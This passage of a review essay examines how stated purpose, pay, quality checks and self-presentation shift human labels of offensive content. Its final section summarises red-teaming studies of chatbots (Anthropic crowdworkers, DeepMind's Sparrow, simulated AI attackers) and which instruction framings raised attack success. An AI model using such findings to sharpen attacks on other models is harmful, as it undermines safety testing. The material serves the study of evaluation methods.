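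People also have to take in the information before it can affect them. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some participants could choose whether to let their data train an AI and whether to read how the training would work. Most agreed to the training without reading the details, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about it. Those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, people spent about as much time on a long notice as on a short one, and the two notices had about the same effect.

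People chose whether to read the notice, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness. But the result fits the earlier experiments, in which every participant got a reminder in every round. It also suggests that the average effect of a notice depends heavily on how many people read it. If a notice moved readers by 0.6 standard deviations and a quarter of people read it, the average would rise by only 0.15. The dataset would then mix two groups who had effectively done different tasks.

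### Is the shift an error?

Treiman and colleagues regard the shift as a problem, because developers often assume that training data show how people normally behave. An AI trained to predict which offers people will accept will predict too many rejections if its data come from people who knew they were training it. People who know they are training an AI may also have worse aims than making it fair. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations, to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours.

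Developers also have good reason to want this shift in preference data. A developer who collects comparisons of chatbot answers usually wants to know how the chatbot should behave, which may differ from what each labeler enjoys. A labeler might laugh at a cruel joke and still not want a chatbot to tell it to strangers. Both reactions are sincere, but she answers the developer's question better if she marks the joke down than if she reports only her amusement.

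Researchers should decide whether to measure reactions or collect opinions about a policy, and say so in the instructions. Thinking about a future filter distracts labelers in a study of what readers find offensive, but it is part of their job when they are helping decide what the filter should block. The comparison with voting has a weakness because nobody chose the labelers to represent the people who will use the system. Treiman and colleagues also point out that people disagree about what is fair outside simple games, for example when hospitals allocate kidneys.

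Even a requester who wants labelers to think about policy may get exaggerated answers. Suppose that a system's harm score for a message is a weighted average of one labeler's rating y, with weight w, and the average rating m that she expects from everyone else. She wants the score to match her own view y*, but also dislikes misreporting. She picks the y that minimizes

(y − y*)² + c[wy + (1 − w)m − y*]²

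where c says how much she cares about the system's score. Setting the derivative to zero gives

y − y* = (y* − m) × cw(1 − w) / (1 + cw²)

She therefore exaggerates her difference from the others. With the invented values c = 1, w = 0.5 and m = 40, a labeler who privately thinks 60 reports 64, and one who privately thinks 20 reports 16. In the first section's toy model, by contrast, pressure from a shared norm brought two labelers closer together.

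In a large project, w might be 0.001. The labeler who thinks 60 would then gain almost nothing by exaggerating, and would report 60.02. Strategic exaggeration should therefore be negligible if labelers realize how little influence they have. But people vote in elections they have almost no chance of deciding, so labelers may also like to register a strong opinion regardless of its effect. A project can further weaken the strategic reason to exaggerate by using the median rating, because a labeler already above the median can't raise it by going higher.

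### What a purpose does to paid work

The best evidence on how purpose affects paid labeling comes from *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012). Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the US and India to mark 90 cells in each medical image. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. One group learned that they were marking tumor cells to help medical researchers, who thanked them. Another group marked "objects of interest" and learned nothing about the purpose. A third group got the same description as the second, plus a warning that the researchers would not keep their labels. Pay started at ten cents for the first image and fell by a cent per image to a minimum of two cents.

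| | Tumor cells | No purpose given | Labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labeled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average images, among those who labeled any | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Cells marked to within two pixels | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Telling workers about the medical purpose mainly increased how much they labeled. Multiplying the share who labeled anything by their average number of images gives about 5.7 images per worker who started, compared with 4.7 when workers didn't know the purpose, an increase of 23%. After Chandler and Kapelner adjusted for country, knowing the purpose raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, which was not significant, though there was weak evidence of a larger gain among Americans.

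Telling people that their labels would be discarded did not significantly change how many images they labeled, but it reduced their accuracy by 7.2 points in the adjusted analysis. The gap in the table is about half as large because the table weights every worker equally, while the analysis weights every image equally. This suggests that the people who labeled the most images became particularly careless.

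Workers who knew that nobody would keep their labels may have done poor work because they also knew that nobody would check them, an explanation Chandler and Kapelner offer. This seems more likely than the task's lack of meaning, because in a survey afterward these workers rated the task about as meaningful as the group with no stated purpose did (3.44 and 3.54 out of 5). But the survey reached only people who had finished, and those who found the task most pointless may have left.

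Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues compared requesters presented as charitable with those presented as commercial in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*. They found that presenting a task as helping others could improve work quality, whereas earlier research had mostly linked higher pay to greater willingness or speed. Together, these experiments suggest that a worthy purpose increases effort, but it isn't clear whether the extra effort reliably makes labels more accurate.

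Cells have known positions, so motivation can only make a worker more accurate or more productive. With harm labels, the more motivated workers may also hold particular opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a project's labelers are strict and flag 40% of items, while the other half are lenient and flag 20%. If everyone labels the same number of items, the project flags 30% of them. If a stated safety purpose leads only the strict labelers to label 23% more items, the share rises to 31%, without anybody changing an answer. The project could prevent this small shift by giving everyone the same number of items.

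### Does the sponsor's name matter?

Requesters who don't state their purpose still usually reveal who they are. In *Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias in Online Political Science Surveys?*, Leeper and Thorson (2019) tested whether people respond differently when an online survey appears to come from a university or a marketing firm. They found no evidence that the apparent sponsor affected careless answering, demand effects or socially desirable responding. People with more experience of online surveys didn't give better or worse answers either.

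This is reassuring for ordinary surveys, where people probably pay little attention to the logo on the consent page. But a university and a marketing firm don't obviously want opposite answers to a political survey. A labeler who sees the name of a child protection charity or a free speech group can guess much more easily which labels it might prefer. The most direct test for harm labels would give everyone the same items and instructions, but show some people the charity's name and others the free speech group's.

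### Approval ratings, rejected work and agreement checks

Survey sponsors usually pay people regardless of their answers, but labeling requesters often don't. On Mechanical Turk, a requester can reject finished work, in which case the worker isn't paid and her approval rating falls. Some requesters admit only workers with high ratings; Woodley and colleagues, for example, required 99%.

A single rejection can do a lot of harm to a worker near such a threshold. A worker with 495 approvals out of 500 tasks has a rating of exactly 99%. One more rejection lowers it to 98.8%, and she then needs 99 approvals in a row to recover. She therefore has good reason to avoid any answer that a requester might count as a mistake.

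Requesters often decide what counts as a mistake by comparing a label with an answer key or with other people's labels. Suppose that a labeler privately thinks a joke is harmless but believes with probability q that the key says "harmful". The project checks a share k of items, a failed check costs her L cents in lost pay and future work, and giving an answer she doesn't believe bothers her as much as losing h cents. If she answers honestly, she expects to lose kLq. If she calls the joke harmful, she expects to lose kL(1 − q) + h. She does better by misreporting when

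kL(2q − 1) > h

Take h = 1. The table shows how sure she has to be about the key before it pays to abandon her own view.

| Cost of a failed check | Share of items checked | Misreports if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 10% | Never |
| 50 cents | 10% | 60% |
| 50 cents | 100% | 51% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Occasional checks with small penalties give a labeler little reason to misreport. If every item counts and her future work is at stake, she should follow the key whenever she thinks it probably disagrees with her. This is the material motive that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, and it applies even if she doesn't care about pleasing the requester or looking decent.

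When the check compares labelers with each other, q becomes her estimate of what the majority will say. The other labelers are making the same estimate, so if they all expect the majority to be strict, they may all give strict answers, even if most privately disagree.

Checks are useful when the task is to apply a written policy. They also prevent the kind of carelessness that Chandler and Kapelner found when labelers were told their work would be discarded. But they cause problems when a project asks for personal opinions. Such a project could instead check only items with an uncontroversial answer and tell labelers that disagreement on the others will never affect their pay.

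It is harder to say how often labelers misreport for this reason, since the closest experimental test is still Mummolo and Peterson's 25-cent bonus. Published descriptions of labeling work often don't give enough detail to tell how much a labeler stood to lose by disagreeing. Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021), in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, note that most papers in earlier reviews left out details such as worker qualifications and the criteria for rejecting work.

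### Testing a stated safety purpose

The experiments on AI training measured decisions about money, and the experiments on paid labeling used medical images. In the nearest work on rule-breaking content, Balagopalan and colleagues told some labelers where the labels would apply, such as in a respectful online forum. They didn't compare this with telling labelers a purpose, such as making an AI system safer.

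Telling labelers "your labels will help make AI safer" could have several effects at once. They might try harder, infer that the requester wants many flags, or think about what a chatbot should do instead of how they feel about a message. To separate these effects, a project could randomly assign labelers to read that their labels will train a safety filter, that their labels will only help describe public opinion, or nothing about how the labels will be used. It would combine these messages with demand treatments and keep pay, checks and the definition of harm the same.

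Having everyone rate some items before anyone learns the purpose would help. If labelers want to please the requester, strict and lenient people's ratings should mostly shift in the same direction afterward. If they want to influence the filter, strict people may become stricter and lenient people more lenient. This comparison needs the group that reads nothing about the purpose, because people with extreme first ratings tend to give more moderate ones the second time even when nothing has changed.

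## Do labelers judge offensive content so as to appear decent?

Some labelers probably do, but we don't know how many or how much it changes their ratings. In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, the share of labelers who said that a tweet could offend someone fell from 43% to 30% when they were told that its author was probably Black. They may have been trying not to look prejudiced, but knowing who wrote a tweet can also change what it means. Labelers' ratings of racist posts are strongly related to their beliefs about race, as we'd expect if most of them are saying what they think.

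### The safe answer can be strict or lenient

A labeler who calls a slur harmless may worry that she will look callous. If she calls a phrase racist when Black people use it among themselves, she may worry that she will look ignorant or prejudiced. The hypothesis is that such worries move her label away from her private judgment and toward the answer that feels safest. She may be concerned with how she looks to the requester, to other labelers or only to herself. If she has changed her mind about a post, her label may move in the same direction, but she isn't misreporting her judgment.

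The answer that best protects a labeler's reputation depends on which mistake she fears more. She flags a post if she thinks the chance that it breaks the rules is above F / (F + M). F and M refer to the same mistakes as in the wording experiments, but here F is the damage to her reputation from a wrong accusation and M is the damage from a missed violation. If excusing a real slur would embarrass her three times as much as objecting to a harmless joke, her threshold is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, so she will flag many posts that she thinks are probably fine.

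Suppose the next post is a friendly greeting between Black users that contains a reclaimed slur, a word that its former targets now use among themselves. If wrongly condemning it would be three times as embarrassing as wrongly excusing it, her threshold for flagging it rises to 75%. She is too strict on the first post and too lenient on this one, so her overall flagging rate may look normal.

Lopsided errors alone don't prove that labelers care about their image, because language models make them too and have no reputation to protect. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) found that one model missed 73% of offensive tweets and another wrongly flagged 60% of tweets that weren't hate speech.

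### Telling labelers who wrote a tweet

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that labelers of existing datasets were more likely to mark tweets as offensive if they contained features of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. A classifier trained on one such dataset wrongly classified 46% of inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in English associated with white users. This problem prompted the experiment on authors' race.

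The researchers tested whether labelers would judge these tweets differently if they knew more about the author. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets in three versions of a Mechanical Turk task. One group of 110 workers saw only the tweet, a second group of 143 also saw the dialect an AI system detected, and a third group of 81 saw the tweet and the author's likely race. The table shows their answers for tweets in African American English.

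| | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to you: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offensive to you: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| Could offend anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |

If we count each "maybe" as half a yes, showing either the likely race or the dialect lowered answers about "anyone" by roughly 0.25 standard deviations. Showing the likely race lowered answers about "you" by just under 0.2. Showing the dialect lowered them by less than 0.1, which wasn't statistically significant.

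Labelers may have used the information to interpret the tweets. The same word can be an insult from a stranger or a greeting from a friend, and labelers can't tell which from the tweet alone. If so, their private judgments changed and the new labels are better. But Sap, Card and colleagues also mention research suggesting that people suppress stereotypes to avoid seeming prejudiced, which could have influenced the answers. A labeler who still found a tweet offensive might have decided not to say so after reading that its author was probably Black.

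The author's race reduced the odds of a yes by about 40% on both questions. If labelers mainly wanted to look unprejudiced, we might expect a larger effect on the personal question, because that answer reveals more about them. The similar effects are only weak evidence against this motive, since a labeler could feel uneasy about saying yes to either question.

The workers may also have been doing what the requester asked. The instructions in the race version said that certain words are "considered harmless when spoken by Black folks", and the worked examples marked a tweet with a reclaimed slur as not toxic. The instructions also warned that workers whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for" might get fewer tasks in future. A worker who disagreed with the examples therefore had a financial reason to follow them, even if she didn't care about appearing decent.

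The statistical evidence is also less certain than the published p-values (all below 0.001) suggest. In the race group, 81 workers gave 6,755 ratings, an average of 83 tweets each, so a few unusually lenient workers could have had a large influence on the results. Sap, Card and colleagues describe the three groups as distinct, but don't say that they assigned workers to them at random.

More recent work supports the idea that the identity of a post's author is useful context, but suggests that it doesn't settle what the post means. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people from communities that have reclaimed a slur against gay people, Black people or women. Each participant judged posts containing the slur their own community had reclaimed, and said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the community and if its author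 didn't.

These labelers disagreed with each other almost as much as if they had answered at random. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement read like kappa, was between 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs. Agreement was barely higher when the post's author was specified as a community member. For the decision to report a post, alpha was 0.18 in that case and 0.15 for an outside author. In interviews, labelers attributed their judgments to their own experiences with the words. If they had all been giving the same socially safe answer, they would probably have agreed much more. They could still have been protecting their image in front of different audiences, but sincere disagreement is the simpler explanation.

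### Beliefs about race and ratings of racism

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Mechanical Turk workers to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords but no slurs. The workers then answered questions about their politics and values, including a standard set designed to measure racist beliefs.

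The strongest relationships were for the prejudiced posts. The table shows how ratings of racism in these posts correlated with what people believed.

| Belief or trait | Correlation with racism ratings |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 |

Women rated the prejudiced posts 0.34 standard deviations more racist than men did. Black workers found the posts somewhat more offensive than white workers did (3.85 vs. 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were didn't differ significantly.

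Sincere disagreement easily explains these correlations, without anyone hiding their views. One of the posts was a question about why there is no white history month. A person who thinks society exaggerates racism will honestly find this less racist than someone who thinks the opposite.

Self-presentation could also produce the correlations, because the questions about racist beliefs are themselves embarrassing to answer honestly. Someone who wants to look unprejudiced may deny racist beliefs and also rate the posts as very racist. To see how strong this motive would have to be, write the two answers as

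post rating = v + c and belief score = b − c

where v is her private view of the posts, b is her private belief and c is how far she shades both answers. Suppose that v and b are unrelated across people and each have a variance of 1, while c is unrelated to both and has variance k. The correlation between the two answers is then −k / (1 + k). To get −0.57, k has to be about 1.35, which means that image concerns would explain 57% of the variation in both answers. That's hard to believe for an online questionnaire, but image concerns could still explain a smaller part of the correlation.

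People who scored high on racist beliefs had evidently done little to hide them. When they also rated prejudiced posts as mild, they were answering consistently rather than trying to look decent. People with low scores were more likely to have adjusted their answers to look decent, if anyone did, but the study can't distinguish them from people who answered sincerely.

People with traditional values found swearwords more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), as did conservatives (0.17). For the posts in African American English, racist beliefs correlated only weakly with ratings of racism (0.09), and black and white workers didn't differ in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study with 173 workers and 571 posts, more conservative workers rated these posts as both more offensive and more racist, especially if they contained a reclaimed slur. Because people who are lenient about one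 kind of post can be strict about another, hiring "stricter" labelers would not make a dataset uniformly stricter.

### Who the labeler is

A labeler's identity seems to matter less on average than her beliefs, and its effect depends on the content. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) found no significant difference between men's and women's ratings of offensiveness, although the study of prejudiced posts did find a difference. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports that bias often depends on the combination of labeler and target. For example, transgender women were especially sensitive to hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people, while young adults tended to underestimate hate against people with impaired sight or hearing.

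*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these comparisons. The raters were African Americans, LGBTQ Americans, and a control group of Americans who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means the control group was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control compared with African American raters | Control compared with LGBTQ raters |
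|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.96 means the control group would call 19.4% toxic. The relative difference is larger for threats, but if African American raters saw threats in 2% of comments, the control group would still see them in about 1.4%.

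Ratings of individual comments varied more. For about 12% of comments, the control group's average toxicity rating differed from that of one of the other groups by at least one point on a four-point scale, in either direction. Some of this is chance, since each average comes from only five people. If similar people's ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of 0.8, two random groups of five will differ by a point or more on roughly 5% to 8% of comments.

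Goyal and colleagues also note that 71% of the high-disagreement comments mentioned identities, compared with about 50% of those with no disagreement. But they chose two-thirds of all the comments for mentioning African American or LGBTQ people, so 71% is only slightly more than we'd expect.

The raters knew that the researchers had grouped them by identity. An African American rater might reasonably have concluded that the researchers wanted her to notice attacks on Black people, which would be a demand effect. She might also have felt a duty to speak for her community. Neither seems to have changed the averages much, although we can't tell how the raters would have answered if they hadn't known about the grouping.

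### Predicting what other people find offensive

In vicarious labeling, a labeler says how other people would rate an item instead of rating it herself. This may help when people hide their own views, because they may be more willing to reveal an unpopular opinion if they can attribute it to others.

Even in the control group of the experiment on tweet authors' race, labelers said a tweet was offensive to them in 27% of answers, but said it could offend anyone in 43%. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that they were hiding their own discomfort, because "yes" is the right answer to the question about anyone even if only one person in a hundred would object to the tweet.

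Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, had about 750 Democrats, Republicans and independents rate 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. Participants said how offensive they found each comment and how offensive they thought the other political groups would find it. The researchers could check these predictions against those groups' own answers.

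The table uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of labels. Each row shows how well the predicting group's own verdicts matched the other group's actual verdicts, and how well its predictions matched them.

| Who predicts whom | General comments: own verdicts | General comments: predictions | Abortion: own verdicts | Abortion: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans predict Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
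| Independents predict Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Democrats predict Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents predict Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Democrats predict independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Republicans predict independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

For general comments, people's predictions of another group's reaction were hardly better than their own verdicts as a guide to that reaction. People may have projected their own feelings onto the other group, or adjusted for the difference on the wrong comments. On abortion, their predictions were worse than their own verdicts in every row of the table.

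Republicans and independents agreed fairly well about which abortion comments Democrats would find offensive, with a kappa of 0.57, but neither group's predictions matched what Democrats said. It's much more likely that Republicans and independents shared a mistaken idea of what offends Democrats than that Democrats hid their reactions and everyone else saw through them. A project that treated agreement between predictions as a sign of accuracy would be badly misled. For comments about guns, nearly all the kappas were close to zero, including those between groups' own verdicts, so those answers may be too noisy to interpret.

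Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analyzed the same dataset and argue that people answer more honestly when asked about another group, because the question gives them some distance. They take this idea from Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004), which asks people for their own answer and an estimate of how others will answer. But Prelec's method also scores answers in a way that rewards honesty, whereas these labelers earned a flat ten cents per comment.

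Pandita and colleagues' results don't test honesty either. Republicans agreed with each other slightly more when predicting Democrats' reactions (alpha 0.16) than when giving their own (0.14). They may have been more candid about Democrats, but a shared stereotype would have the same effect. Pandita and colleagues also warn against reading their p-values as tests of statistical significance, so small differences like this one deserve little weight.

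Outsiders can overestimate or underestimate how toxic a group's members find a post. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked 828 people in the US whether posts would be toxic to the group mentioned in them, a task called vicarious labeling when the labeler is outside that group. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders for posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, but lower ratings for posts about Asian people.

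The higher ratings fit the idea that outsiders flag doubtful posts to be safe. The lower ratings for posts about Asian people don't fit it, unless outsiders feel less pressure to condemn those posts. Outsiders may instead know less about which remarks Asian Americans find hurtful. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans are more sensitive to harm against some groups, which could involve concern for their own image, sincere concern about the harm, or both.

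### What a gap between the two answers can mean

Suppose a labeler rates a joke 30 out of 100 for harm and predicts that others would rate it 50. It's tempting to conclude that she privately thinks 50 and wants to look relaxed about it. But this assumes that she based her prediction entirely on her own view. More generally, we can write her prediction as

p = λy* + (1 − λ)m

where y* is her private rating, m is what she has learned about other people, and λ is how much she projects her own view onto them. With λ = 1, a private rating of 50 gives a prediction of 50, so her report of 30 hides 20 points. With λ = 0.5 and m = 70, a private rating of 30 also gives a prediction of 50. In this case her report of 30 is completely honest.

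A labeler who finds a joke offensive and one who only says so to appear decent can give it the same rating, so their answers don't distinguish them. Comparing averages helps a little. If a random sample of labelers rates the joke, and each also predicts the sample's average rating, the average rating and the average prediction should match as long as everyone is honest and well informed. A gap means that people are misreporting their own views, misjudging other people's, or both. To find out which, a project has to change something that affects only one of these, such as who will see the labels.

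### Varying who sees the labels

None of these studies varied whether anyone could trace a label to the person who gave it, though Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Agreeing to Disagree* that publishing judgments of offensiveness could raise ethical issues. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of answers, such as the one in which students gave more acceptable opinions when they thought their peers would see them.

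A direct test would randomly assign labelers to one of two conditions. In the anonymous condition, nobody could link the labels to them. In the public condition, other labelers would see their names next to their labels. Half of each group would also learn who wrote each post, without any instructions about which words are harmless. The results for posts in which Black authors use a reclaimed slur might look like these invented figures for the share flagged:

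| | Author not shown | Author shown |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous labels | 43% | 33% |
| Public labels | 45% | 28% |

Knowing the author lowers flagging by 10 points when labels are anonymous and by 17 when they are public. The extra 7 points would be good evidence that labelers care how they look to others. The other 10 could come from useful context or from labelers' concern for their self-image, which anonymity doesn't remove.

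The posts should include some where flagging is probably the safe answer, such as crude attacks on a minority. Beforehand, a separate group of labelers would say which answers their peers would approve of. If labelers choose answers to look good, making their labels public should shift the labels for each kind of post toward the approved answer. If they instead flag more of every kind of post, they may just be stricter when watched.

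Pay must not depend on the labels, or people in the public condition may fear losing work. As in the earlier designs, the project could add demand treatments and a few posts with obvious answers.

The experiment would need a fairly large sample if the effect is as small as the 0.13 standard deviations found among students. If each person labels 20 posts of the same kind and each person's answers correlate with one another at 0.05, each of the four groups needs about 180 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between the two effects of showing the author. If the correlation is 0.2, which is plausible for people with firm views about slurs, each group needs about 445.

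## How do instructions, pay and role affect what red-teamers find and report?

Red-teamers have to judge what to try and whether the result counts as harm, and instructions can change both judgments. People asked to make a chatbot break one particular rule found more violations of it than people given a general brief. In simulations with AI attackers, instructions that included examples led to more successful attacks. There is less evidence about pay, and none of these studies tested whether people exaggerate the harm they find because finding harm is their job.

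### Too many failures or too few

A red-teamer shows a demand effect when she counts a doubtful answer as a failure because she thinks the requester hopes for a long list. Reporting a real failure isn't a demand effect, since finding failures is her job. Wanting to look skilled, or feeling that an afternoon without results is wasted, can inflate the number of reported failures in the same way.

Discomfort can have the opposite effect. A red-teamer who would be ashamed to type a request, even if nobody else will see it, may choose a milder topic or give up early.

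The two errors can cancel out in the overall success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of attempts about ordinary rudeness succeed and 40% of attempts about sexual violence do. If red-teamers divide their attempts equally, 25% succeed overall. If they devote only 5% of their attempts to sexual violence because they find it unpleasant, 11.5% succeed. If they also report 15% of their unsuccessful attempts as successes, the reported rate is about 25% again. But about 90% of the reported successes now concern rudeness, compared with 20% under equal division and honest reporting.

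### From an open invitation to a named rule

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 carried out by people and 190 by software. They identified thirteen dimensions along which the instructions vary. Four concern the text: how specifically it names a type of harm, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. Four concern the participants: their expertise, their role, their incentives, and whether they work at the same time. The other five are the system under attack, the rules of conduct, the limits on time or attempts, the method of evaluation, and the required format for findings. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may differ on almost all the other dimensions.

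In an early red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 US crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly, and collected 38,961 attempts (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The instructions listed a few topics as suggestions but deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and workers chose topics within their own tolerance for unpleasant material.

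This freedom produced a wide range of attempts but also left gaps. The models were trained partly on code, yet the researchers saw no attempts to obtain harmful code. They could have suggested such attempts in the instructions, but they didn't want to limit people's creativity. Anthropic's staff also found a successful type of attack that didn't appear in the published data. About 50 workers made 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, so the interests and taboos of a few people largely determined what the exercise covered.

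DeepMind gave the people red-teaming its chatbot Sparrow much narrower instructions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), each participant saw a single rule, such as a ban on threats or on financial advice. They tried to make the chatbot break it, then said whether the chatbot had done so.

The same team compared narrow and open instructions using 1,078 conversations with a baseline chatbot. In 538, participants targeted one specific rule. In the other 540, they targeted a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other people rated all the conversations, so the results don't depend on how successful participants thought they were.

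Participants were more likely to elicit a violation of a rule when they were targeting it. This was especially true of financial advice, which people with the general rule rarely thought to try even though it was on their list. But at least 19 conversations under the general rule (between 3% and 4%) revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered. Open instructions can therefore reveal problems that nobody has written a rule about, though specific ones are better for filling known gaps.

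This is good evidence that people search where the instructions point them, but not of a framing effect, because the task itself changed. Obtaining financial advice is a different task from obtaining anything harmful.

### Simulated attackers with instructions written for people

Feffer and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, but with AI models instead of human red-teamers. They started with five sets of instructions from real exercises, including the one at Anthropic. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, their bodies or their minds) at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest instructions named physical harm, the middle level named loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular poison.

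This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks for each set and tried them on five target models, making 22,500 attempts. Technical failures left 20,812 usable responses. Another model scored each response from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as a success.

| Instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
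| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Broad description of the harm | 18.3% |
| Middle level of detail | 16.1% |
| One specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short text | 18.0% |
| Medium text | 14.9% |
| Long text | 19.2% |

Success rose again at the most specific level only for psychological harm, where the rates at the three levels of detail were 20.7%, 16.0% and 22.7%. For harm to autonomy and physical harm, success fell with each increase in detail. Feffer and colleagues suggest that focus helps an attacker unless the target is too narrow or the model's defenses against it are especially strong.

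The harm named in the instructions affected attack success nearly as much as the target model did. In the study's statistical model, a typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by 1.31. From a starting point of 17%, the success rate would rise to about 20% with the first change or 21% with the second. The main patterns also appeared when a more advanced model was the attacker or the target.

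The researchers assigned the type of harm and the level of detail, but examples and definitions came with the original instructions. Of the five original sets, the UK AI Security Institute's had both, Anthropic's had only examples, Meta's had only definitions, and the other two had neither. If each set produced about the same number of usable responses, attacks based on Anthropic's must have succeeded about 2 × (21.7 − 15.1) = 13 percentage points more often than those based on Meta's.

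Much of what looks like two separate findings comes from that one contrast. Meta's instructions also differed from Anthropic's in other ways, such as limiting messages to 30 words, so we can't tell whether the examples and definitions caused the difference. Comparing instructions by length has the same problem, because it partly means comparing organizations. The shortest original had 73 words, the longest had 373, and the other three had between 138 and 169. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that these results are observational.

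An AI attacker is also a poor substitute for a person in studying motives, because it doesn't get tired, need the money or worry about what its colleagues will think. The AI attackers were less successful when given a formal definition of harm, and one explanation Feffer and colleagues offer is that the definition may trigger refusals that models learn in training. People have no such training, and a clear definition might help them search. The simulations show that instructions written for people can change what an AI attacker achieves. This makes it plausible that the same instructions affect people, but nobody has observed this in a comparable experiment with people.

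### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Ganguli and colleagues asked red-teamers to rate their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. By this measure, about 35% of attempts succeeded. Three reviewers then read 1,000 of the conversations and rated them on the same scale.

Agreement among the red-teamer and the three reviewers was poor to fair. Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as success and the rest as failure. If about 35% of these attempts counted as successes, a kappa of 0.49 means two raters would disagree about roughly 23% of them.

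Without the red-teamer's own rating, kappa rose to 0.55. This hints that people judge their own attempts a little differently from how strangers judge them, but kappa measures only agreement, so it doesn't show whether red-teamers claim too many successes or too few. Any difference could also come from what the red-teamer knows rather than from vanity or a wish to please. She knows what she was trying to obtain and may recognize harm in an answer that looks innocent to a reviewer.

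At each turn of the exercise, the worker also chose the more harmful of two answers, and the researchers used these choices to train a model that scored how harmless each answer was. Exaggeration should affect these choices less, since it can leave the order of two answers unchanged.

According to the automatic scores, assistants trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the red-teamers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The scores aren't a neutral check on the ratings, because RLHF had trained these assistants to do well on the same scoring model. An independent panel of human judges would be more convincing than either measure.

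More specific questions can help judges agree. For the conversations that Glaese and colleagues collected, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 on the general question about harm (0.29 to 0.46). Detailed guidelines have a similar effect on hate speech labels, but judges who agree may still miss some kinds of harm. The researchers discarded "unsure" answers, both when they measured agreement and when they calculated that Sparrow broke its rules in 8% of adversarial conversations, so these figures leave out the cases that judges found hardest.

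Researchers often let their dataset or software determine what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Just 13 included human annotation in their evaluation.

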